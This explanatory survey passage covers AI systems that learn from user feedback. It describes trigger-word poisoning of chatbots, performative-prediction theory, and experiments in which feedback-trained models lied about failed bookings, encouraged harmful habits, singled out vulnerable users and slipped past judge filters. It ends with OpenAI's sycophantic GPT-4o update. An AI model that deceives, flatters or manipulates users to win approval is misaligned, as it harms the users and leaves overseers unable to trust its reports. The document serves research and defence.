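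A more selective attack made the bot abusive only when a message contained a trigger word. With 10 percent of conversations poisoned, the BART bot gave toxic replies to 75 percent of messages containing the trigger and to about 1 percent of the others, so casual testing would probably have missed the change. BlenderBot resisted this attack unless the abuse was repetitive, and repetitive abuse is easier to detect.

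The defences relied on classifiers that recognise toxic language. The best one removed toxic messages from the training data and screened the finished bot's replies. At 30 percent poisoning, it cut the BART bot's rate of toxic replies to abusive messages from 60.5 to 5.4 percent. When the attacker swapped words for synonyms until a publicly available toxicity classifier no longer flagged the messages, the rate rose to 18 percent, or 37 percent if only the training data was filtered. A defender also has to guess what kind of abuse to expect. A filter trained only on insults missed about 30 percent of the attacker's messages to the BART bot. *Optimus* (2025) later extended the tests to bots that learn to agree with abusive messages, in replies that may contain no offensive words.

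Weeks and colleagues did not test any defence based on who is writing. Ju and colleagues' approach would probably have caught a single account that sent only abuse, but it would have no history to score if an attacker used a new account for every conversation.

### Collecting all the time, training now and then

The title of the BlenderBot 3 report describes a chatbot that "continually" learns, but Shuster and colleagues explained in a footnote to that word that they would train the model in large successive batches and not update it online. Kreutzer and colleagues had planned much the same approach at eBay. They trained on stored logs because a company has to test an update before its customers see it, and they intended to retrain regularly on batches of customer behaviour.

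Filtering feedback also requires collecting it in batches. Ju and colleagues could not have judged a user by one label, and their classifier needed a whole dataset to learn from. Batches also give people time to check what the system is learning. After the first round of retraining BlenderBot 3, Xu and colleagues noticed that their reward model missed repeated phrases and missing punctuation, so they wrote rules to catch these faults before the second round. A system that retrained every hour would have kept rewarding them until someone noticed.

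The drawback was that corrections came late. Meta launched BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, and Xu and colleagues published the improved version in June 2023. A fault that showed on the first day therefore took up to ten months to correct, though some of that time was the ordinary pace of research. The only measurement of the effect of such delay comes from Hancock and colleagues, who compared a bot that they retrained halfway through collecting corrections with one that they retrained only at the end. Retraining halfway gained 0.4 percentage points. That is a small difference, and in small talk a fault does little harm before it is fixed.

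These experiments were also too short to show what repeated updating does. Hancock and colleagues sent a retrained bot back to its users once, and Xu and colleagues ran all three rounds on the same stored conversations. Ju and colleagues left open whether errors would compound over many cycles or the model would correct itself.

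## Systems that shape the feedback they learn from: theory and simulation, 2020–2024

A chatbot that learns from its conversations helps create its own training data, because its replies affect what people ask next, what they come to expect and whether they return. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers used mathematics and simulations to study whether errors in this loop fade or grow over many updates. They worked out when repeated retraining stops changing the model much, but also found that the resulting model can be bad, and that a language model trained to win people's approval can learn to deceive them.

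### When retraining settles down

If a bank expects a customer to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such a prediction performative because acting on it changes the outcome. When the bank later retrains its model on the customer's record, the model learns from an outcome that its earlier version helped cause.

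Perdomo and colleagues analysed a simple form of retraining. The developer releases a model, collects the data that result from its use, finds the model that fits those data best, releases that one and starts again. A model is stable if retraining returns it unchanged. Whether the process reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε (epsilon),** measures how strongly the data react to the model. If the parameters of two models (their adjustable numbers, such as weights) are a distance d apart, the data they bring about differ by at most ε × d. The difference between two sets of data is the average distance one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other.
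- **Smoothness, β (beta),** limits how strongly training reacts to the data. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures the model's errors, by following its slope, or gradient. If a data point moves by a distance d, the gradient changes by at most β × d. The same limit applies when the parameters move.
- **Strong convexity, γ (gamma),** measures how clearly the loss singles out one best model. Away from its lowest point, the loss must rise at least as fast as (γ/2) × distance². When γ is small, the valley around the best model is nearly flat, and a slight change in the data can move its lowest point a long way.

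Suppose two models are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients differ by at most βεd, and the models that best fit the two sets of data are at most (βε/γ)d apart. If ε is below γ/β, this distance is less than d, so each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and every starting point leads to the same stable model. The distance to that model shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round, so a few rounds are often enough.

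The guarantee fails if ε reaches γ/β, or if the loss is not smooth or not strongly convex. For each case, Perdomo and colleagues construct an example in which retraining never settles. They also give a simple example in which the data react too abruptly for any ε to describe. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is one half or more and 1 if it is lower, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

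A model with a single parameter shows the difference between settling and running away. Let the parameter be the amount of praise in a chatbot's replies, on an invented scale. People who are used to no praise want 1 unit of it, and their taste grows with what they already receive. Each retraining gives users what they currently prefer, so:

next = 1 + c × current

If the loss is half the squared error, β and γ both equal 1 and c is the sensitivity, so the threshold is c = 1. A chatbot that starts with no praise then develops as follows:

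| Retraining | c = 0.5 | c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 186.69 |

With c = 0.5, the distance to 2 halves with each retraining. With c = 1.2, each change is 20 percent larger than the last, and the praise grows without limit. The two chatbots are identical after the first retraining, so a developer can't tell from a single update which kind of loop they are in. They would need to check whether successive changes are getting smaller or larger.

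The theorem does not apply directly to a chatbot. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex in its weights, and Perdomo and colleagues assume that developers generally don't know how the data will change in response to a new model. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) brings the framework somewhat closer to practice by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. The framework also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever it is in use. It does not account for users' history with the model, though people who have talked to a flattering chatbot for a year may react differently from people who first used it yesterday.

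### Stable but bad

With c = 0.5, the chatbot settles on 2 units of praise, twice what people wanted before they got used to it. By then they want exactly that much, so their feedback shows no error. The feedback can't show whether they are better off, because it reflects only tastes that the chatbot helped to form.

A stable model, one that retraining no longer changes, can also be the worst one by the developer's own measure. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic prove this with a short example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021). In one version, the model has a single parameter θ (theta), releasing it moves the data point z to 0.75θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. For any fixed z, the best choice is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and moves it closer to 0. But when the effect of the release on z is included, the loss is −¼θ², which is highest at θ = 0.

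If the developer starts at θ = 1, the data point is at 0.75 and the loss is −0.25 (lower is better). Retraining gives θ = 0.75, which would lower the loss on that point to −0.28. But releasing the new model moves the point to 0.5625 and raises the loss to −0.14, so an update that looked like an improvement in testing makes the model worse in use. The same happens in every later round as θ approaches 0, where the loss of a released model is highest.

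This example is contrived, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable models lie close to the best one when the data react weakly enough. In the example, retraining reliably converges on the worst model when ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement and can't tell whether their ideas make sense outside it. They recommend that a developer estimate how the data react to different models, then choose a model with that reaction in mind. For a chatbot, this would mean studying how different versions change what users want, as well as which version users like best today.

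### Updating after every example or after many

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two release schedules for a developer whose data arrive one example at a time. Under greedy deployment, the developer adjusts the model after each example and releases it immediately. Under lazy deployment, the developer adjusts a private copy on many examples, all produced by the version in use, before releasing it.

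Both schedules reach the same stable model if ε is below γ/β. Waiting longer between releases therefore affects how quickly and steadily the model gets there, but doesn't improve the final model.

The praise example with c = 0.9 shows why. The stable level is now 10. Under greedy deployment, raising the praise by 0.1 also raises what users want by 0.09, so the gap between what they get and what they want closes by only 0.01, a change that random variation in single ratings easily hides. Under lazy deployment, what users want stays fixed while the developer collects ratings, so the developer can release a model that matches current tastes. Each release closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 10. If c were close to zero, what users want would hardly change, and collecting more examples before each release would only cause delay.

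Mendler-Dünner and colleagues confirmed this pattern in two experiments. The first used a noisy version of the praise rule, in which the average of the data was 10 + ε × the current estimate. Greedy deployment did better when ε was small, and lazy deployment did better when it was large. The second simulated a bank whose loan applicants changed details such as their number of credit lines to get a better score. Here γ/β was about 0.01. Greedy deployment was preferable at an ε of 0.001. At an ε of 100, far outside the range where either schedule has a guarantee, lazy deployment did much better, and it improved further when the bank waited longer between releases.

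Lazy deployment also needs fewer releases. Ignoring constant factors, greedy deployment needs about 100 examples and 100 releases to bring the expected squared error down to 0.01. A lazy schedule in which the number of examples per release grows with the square of the release number needs about 1,000 examples but only about 10 releases. The lazy schedule is often preferable because many products have plenty of examples, while each release takes engineering work and forces users to adapt.

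In this sense, even Cursor's five-hour cycle is lazy. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) still analyses the same two schedules. The comparison suggests that a developer can safely update often when users' feedback, such as a crash report, hardly depends on the model's past behaviour. Longer intervals are safer when the model may be changing people's tastes.

### Making users easier to predict

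In these examples, the data shift as a side effect of retraining, but a learning system could also benefit from the shift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news service that trains a program to predict which articles users will click. The program can become more accurate by understanding its users better. It can also make them more predictable, by narrowing their interests or driving away those whose clicks are hard to guess.

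Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that an algorithm causes in its own incoming data. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the predicted crash. It becomes a problem when the algorithm improves its score in a way the developer did not intend. For example, a news service's algorithm could become more accurate by driving away less predictable readers.

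Models trained in the ordinary way often don't use this opportunity, because training fits them to current data and ignores how their output affects later data. Krueger and colleagues suspected that a seemingly harmless change to the training procedure could lead models to use it, and they built two small tests of this idea.

In the first test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers. Both averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for each. But if the program guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, the first became perfectly predictable in the next round. The program could therefore make its future task easier by deliberately guessing wrong. In the second test, a program chose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its reward by half a point in that round but lowered it by a full point in the next. Because the researchers had set the program to maximise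 only its immediate reward, it should have defected.

Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, a method that trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often failed both tests, even though the goal of each task was unchanged. Copies that happened to give up reward early had better results later, so they survived the selection.

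Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, failed the second test in 10 of 30 runs even without selection among competing copies, although the researchers had to choose the starting conditions carefully to produce this. A program that usually repeats its last action tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, when rewards are already high. It can then attribute the high reward to its current cooperation, when the reward actually came from cooperating in the previous round.

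The third experiment simulated the news service, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made a user more interested in its subject, and users who liked what they saw returned more often. Users were therefore certain to change, and the experiment measured whether selection among copies increased that change. With population-based training, predictions improved sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra change appeared only once predictions were more than 60 percent accurate, so testing a weak predictor would not have revealed it.

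Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves each copy to a different environment at every step so that it does not benefit from its own earlier sacrifices. This largely worked in the two small tests but failed in the news simulation. They think it failed because the groups of users grew so different that a copy suited to one no longer suited the next.

The simulation is crude, as they admit, but something like the selection they studied could plausibly happen in ordinary product development. Suppose a company gives several versions of a chatbot to separate groups of users for a month and keeps the version whose users are happiest at the end. A version could win because it answered well, or because it made its users more dependent or its demanding users had left. The company would keep it in any of these cases, even if no one had trained any version to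 influence people.

### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs

The programs in those experiments could not talk to anybody. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a language model that could flatter, persuade and lie. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose earlier safety training had left it almost entirely well behaved. They then repeated the following steps until the ratings stopped rising:

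1. The current version of the model talks to thousands of simulated users, whose part another language model plays.
2. The model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view.
3. The researchers treat the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down.
4. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely. It needs only separate good and bad examples, which suits thumbs data, because users rarely rate two answers to the same question.
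5. The updated model starts the next round.

The researchers wrote four settings in which they expected approval to be a poor guide, with about 130,000 different opening situations:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to give in to a harmful habit and likes encouragement | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see that it has | To claim success, talk the user out of booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
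| Advice | The user is considering something risky and will enjoy it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and recommended keeping a close eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

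In the booking setting, users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted an error and good ones when it falsely said they had their tickets, which they could not check. The model also learned to ask users whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather, among similar questions. Real customers would eventually discover that they had no ticket, but a rating collected at the end of the conversation comes too early to reflect that.

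Each conversation began with a new simulated user, and the rules for rating replies stayed the same, so users' tastes did not change between rounds as they do in the praise example. A model can therefore drift a long way without changing anyone's preferences if it can find replies that earn better ratings than they deserve. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming and distinguish it from cases where a system changes people more deeply and lastingly. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, which might have rewarded slower influence, but training became too unstable to produce more harm than the short conversations had.

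Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters, also behaved much worse after the same training. An earlier method, which only trained a model to imitate the best-rated conversations, gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

### Finding the vulnerable two percent

Most people in a real therapy conversation would probably not reward a chatbot for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their habit, and the others rewarded it for sound advice. The model received notes describing each vulnerable user as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and each of the others as independent.

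Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Ratings from the other 98 percent did not prevent this, because the model could get good ratings from both groups by treating them differently.

In a follow-up with equal numbers of both groups, the notes did not mention gullibility and differed only in whether they hinted that a person liked red or blue. The model learned to target the vulnerable group faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted it to be careful. When the researchers removed all differences from the opening situations, the model had to infer each user's group from the conversation. It then made more mistakes, giving harmful replies in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with other users.

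It is unclear how small the vulnerable group could be. In a post about the experiments, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers report that vulnerable users received almost the same amount of harm whatever their share of the population. They suggest that the number of examples matters more than the share, just as a language model can learn about Paris without Paris making up 5 percent of its training data. If they are right, a large user base offers little protection, because even a tiny fraction of a hundred million users is a lot of people.

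Ju and colleagues' filters would be a poor defence because they look for users who often disagree with the crowd, and a vulnerable person who rates most replies sensibly would pass. Removing the ratings of everyone who seemed vulnerable would leave the model with no feedback from the people it was most likely to harm.

### Why safety data and judges sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. They first added existing safety examples to the training data to teach the model to prefer harmless replies. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but had little effect in therapy, even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data.

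The safety training did, however, improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The safety examples were presumably more like the tests than like a conversation with a vulnerable user, so the model could do well on the tests and still behave badly with such a user. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

In the second approach, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read each conversation before training and removed those it judged harmful. The researchers tried several versions, including one that asked the judge a general question about harm, one that gave it a list of principles and one that had it grade harm on a five-point scale. Another version also used some of the rejected conversations as bad examples. The judges often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version solved the problem or was clearly the best, and they failed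 for different reasons in different settings.

In therapy and politics, the judge identified most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them. Among the replies the judge allowed, slightly more indulgent ones received better ratings. The researchers' post argues that the model learned this trend and extended it to replies the judge would have rejected. By the end of therapy training, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation, but the model had already learned the behaviour from the borderline ones. Removing every harmful example is therefore not enough if the harmless ones that remain still reward greater indulgence.

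In booking and advice, the judge missed the subtler forms of manipulation. It stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking. The judge let this through even though it had access to the failed booking and its instructions defined hiding an error from the user as deceptive. The result was arguably worse than with no judge, because a customer without a ticket will eventually notice the lie, but one who was talked out of a trip may never suspect anything.

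A judge may be more useful for checking replies before users see them. In therapy and politics, it could have blocked most of the harmful replies, whatever the model had learned. This would not stop manipulation that the judge doesn't recognise.

Standard tests missed much of the damage even without added safety data. Training on exploitable feedback often left scores for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged. When only 2 percent of therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original, so a developer using these tests to decide on release would have approved it. In a comment under the post, one of the researchers guessed that the tests would reveal much more if each question came with a description of a vulnerable user. This is practical, but testers would need to know which traits to describe, and those may not be obvious, since the relevant trait in the experiment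 with favourite colours was a fondness for red.

Reading the model's reasoning did not reliably expose the problem either. When researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, according to the user's notes, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user painfully. The model still recommended the drug, writing in its reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right." It had not written out its reasoning during training, so training distorted the explanations without ever rewarding them.

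### How much simulated users can show

The researchers wrote the situations and language models supplied the ratings, so no real person took part. The researchers concede that real booking tools don't fail every time and that the advice setting, in which risky choices reliably turn out to be enjoyable, is unrealistic. The results therefore can't show how often a real chatbot would learn to manipulate people.

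Williams and colleagues respond that their argument holds as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. It seems likely that at least that many would, because people enjoy agreement, rate a conversation before its consequences are known, and don't see everything an agent does on their behalf. Repeating the experiment with real people would also have exposed vulnerable users to increasingly harmful advice.

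Simulated users may still exaggerate the effect. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations between chatbots and real people with conversations where a model played the user. Real people were less sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while simulated users were more so. Simulated users were highly agreeable from their first response and became more so, whereas people changed only gradually, so the two kinds of conversation could differ more the longer they lasted. Williams and colleagues used conversations of only one or two turns, which limits this problem, but simulated users who agree too easily may also rate too generously.

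Some evidence from real people is consistent with the simulations. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human judgements led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. In one, a man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot from Chai Research, a company that had published work on training chatbots for engagement. The link to training on feedback is circumstantial, since most companies disclose little about their training and other causes could explain the chatbot's replies.

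Newer models showed a milder version of the problem in a related experiment. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated people. The models learned to imitate whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred. In some runs, they also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Misleading or otherwise harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful.

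The increases were much smaller than in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. The share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent in the worst case, and Llama's share fell. One reason may be that El and Zou trained each model only once, whereas Williams and colleagues repeatedly collected new feedback on the latest version. El and Zou's audiences also had no special liking for harmful content.

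El and Zou tested one result on real people. They showed participants product descriptions that Llama had written before and after training and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56 percent), so what the model had learned from a simulated audience also worked on people, at least a little. Over the same training, the share of its descriptions that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent.

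## Thumbs-up and heart reactions as training rewards, spring 2025

In simulations by Williams and colleagues, language models rewarded for the approval of simulated users learned to flatter and mislead them. In 2025, OpenAI and Meta described what happened when the approval came from the public. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too heavily. Meta ran a controlled experiment with heart reactions and published the kind of measurements that OpenAI did not release.

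### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising whatever they wrote. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes one user who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential." According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

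Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Such a change takes effect quickly because it doesn't change the model's weights, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes it as a weaker tool than further training. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable during the switch.

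Five days was quick compared with the ten months Meta had needed to release a better BlenderBot 3. But the version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Employees called the April version HH and the restored one, released in late March, GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst of the sycophancy, but hundreds of millions of people were still using a sycophantic chatbot.

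Warnings about earlier versions came in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't account for harm that continued through the spring and summer. OpenAI has not disclosed how far users' ratings shaped the versions before and after HH.

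### One reward among several changes

HH was a batch update. OpenAI trained it on data it had already collected, tested it and released it to everyone within two days. Users' clicks that weekend did not change its weights, so the episode is no evidence about online learning. A slower release schedule would not have prevented the episode, because the model had gone wrong before its release.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not disclose what the primary signal measured or how heavily it weighted any of the signals.

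Changes that are harmless on their own can add up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, a lead of 0.3. The thumbs reward, once weighted, favours the flattering reply by 0.2, and a second change favours it by 0.15. The candid reply still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply leads by 0.05. Reinforcement learning then makes flattering replies more likely each time such a choice comes up, so even a narrow lead can change the model's habits. Engineers who tested the two changes separately would have had no reason to expect this.

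Accounts differ on how much thumbs ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." In a longer post a few days later, it said more cautiously that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It added that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were blunter. They said the teams that reviewed how HH was trained had concluded that they gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without each change, and OpenAI has published no such comparison.

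It is also unclear how new the practice was. The first post describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of teaching models to apply OpenAI's principles, while the second says the April update "introduced" the additional reward. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, read the post the same way and thought using thumbs data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

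Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, went further and argued that the reward should never come from users. A model that finds a shortcut to a good score on maths problems gives technically correct but useless answers, whereas one that finds a shortcut to users' approval has learned to manipulate people. This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of reward differently, but a complete ban on rewards from users would also throw away useful complaints. OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

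### Whether approval creates sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually relies on a reward model trained on people's choices between responses. Sycophancy increases if it is more common among the model's highest-scoring replies than among its replies in general. Suppose one in ten of a model's answers to a question flatters the user, but two in ten of its best-rated answers do. Training shifts the model towards its best-rated answers, so it flatters more. This can happen even if raters don't want flattery, as long as they fail to mark it down in otherwise appealing replies.

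By this account, a reward can only amplify what the model already does. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found that models already show a great deal of sycophancy. They tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy gave up a correct answer when the user objected, agreed with the user's stated opinions, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

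Most of the sycophancy came from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. After pre-training, all three models agreed with users' opinions 71 or 72 percent of the time. Fine-tuning raised that to between 80 and 92 percent and made the models' advice more protective of users' self-image, but it made all three less likely to give up a correct answer. In all nine comparisons, the models' sycophancy scores before preference training were at least 92 percent as high as their scores after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in most of the others. The largest later increase came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions from 82 to 94 percent.

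Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' preferences. They add that blaming users is convenient for developers, who benefit when sycophancy keeps people engaged. Their findings could explain why GG was already sycophantic before HH, but they explain less about HH, because none of the three models learned from ratings collected in a live product, and some change between GG and HH plainly made the model worse. The two papers are compatible if earlier training makes a model sycophantic and a badly weighted reward makes it more so.

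### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI had several chances to stop HH. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm done by malicious users. It used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. No release test measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, discouraged it. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, was glad that the company admitted this plainly and hoped it would now test every goal in the Model Spec. A sycophancy test was readily available, as Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

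OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users a new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. HH did best of a handful of candidate versions. Four employees told The New York Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

The A/B test could not catch flattery that users enjoyed, because it relied on the same kind of approval as the training. It could catch a reward that predicted users' reactions badly. If the training had taught the model a style that irritated people from the start, their ratings would have fallen. But when users enjoy flattery, their approval in the test looks like independent confirmation of their approval in training.

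Daily use was no better a measure of whether people benefited. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the participants who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may lead to heavy use as much as result from it, but either way, more daily visits are poor evidence that a model is good for its users.

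The only check that did not depend on approval was a trial by expert staff, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check." Some testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. But according to employees, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In both accounts, staff responsible for spotting such problems warned managers, who released the model because users liked it.

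### How much people like being agreed with

HH succeeded in the A/B test, but many people then complained about it. One possible explanation is that a single flattering reply is pleasant, and the pattern becomes obvious only after many replies or when people compare theirs with other people's. Another is that the average hid a split between people who enjoy agreement and people who can't stand it. Later experiments support the idea of a split, though they also show that most people react badly to less agreement.

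*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. A thumbs-up doesn't record the user's reason, so one given for feeling understood produces the same training reward as one given for good advice.

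People also tend to trust an agreeable model. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more confidence in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity. This makes their ratings less useful for catching errors, because people who trust a model have less reason to check what it tells them.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three had system prompts that asked for objectivity, mild sycophancy and strong sycophancy respectively, and the fourth had no special prompt. They first measured how often each version's final answer was still correct after a user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it from 1 to 5.

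| Version | Correct answers under pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| No special prompt | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

The objective version resisted pressure best but got the worst ratings. Participants found it less respectful and less satisfying than any other version, and their average trust rating for it was 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the version without a special prompt. Its prompt included an instruction to stay respectful and helpful, so deliberate rudeness doesn't explain the ratings. Participants became less sure of their opinions in 13.9 percent of its discussions. They may have learned something in those discussions, but they did not give the model better ratings for it.

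Users, however, rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain suggest that the ordinary model was already so agreeable that making it more so didn't raise its ratings. This result seems to conflict with HH's win over other versions of GPT-4o, but each version in the experiment had only about 50 users, too few to detect the small differences that a company can measure in a large A/B test. HH may also have won partly for reasons other than flattery, since OpenAI had worked on its intelligence and memory too.

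A second experiment tested whether the objective version helped people more. Another 198 people drafted emails, asked the model for feedback and revised them. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, against 7 to 9 with the others, but the final emails were equally good. Users of the objective version therefore had a less pleasant conversation without getting a better email. The tasks were easy, though, and candid feedback might help more with harder ones.

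The prompts that made the model more willing to disagree also made its tone colder, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which change people disliked. They also measured accuracy and ratings in different tasks, so nobody in their study knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one. If people mainly dislike the tone, a developer could train a model to disagree warmly and lose little approval. But if they dislike the disagreement itself, any reward based on their ratings will work against accuracy.

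*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT and found the same split. Some users found the constant validation annoying and no longer believed ChatGPT's assessments of their work, while others valued the validation as emotional support. Only about 1.3 percent of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust. The people who objected loudly to HH may have been a small group who happened to be right, and other users' ratings would have outweighed theirs in a reward that averages everyone's.

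### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even when it could not measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. The April release would have been prevented if a bad "vibe check" had been enough to stop it. But the promise depends on managers accepting vague objections to a popular model, which they had declined to do before that release.

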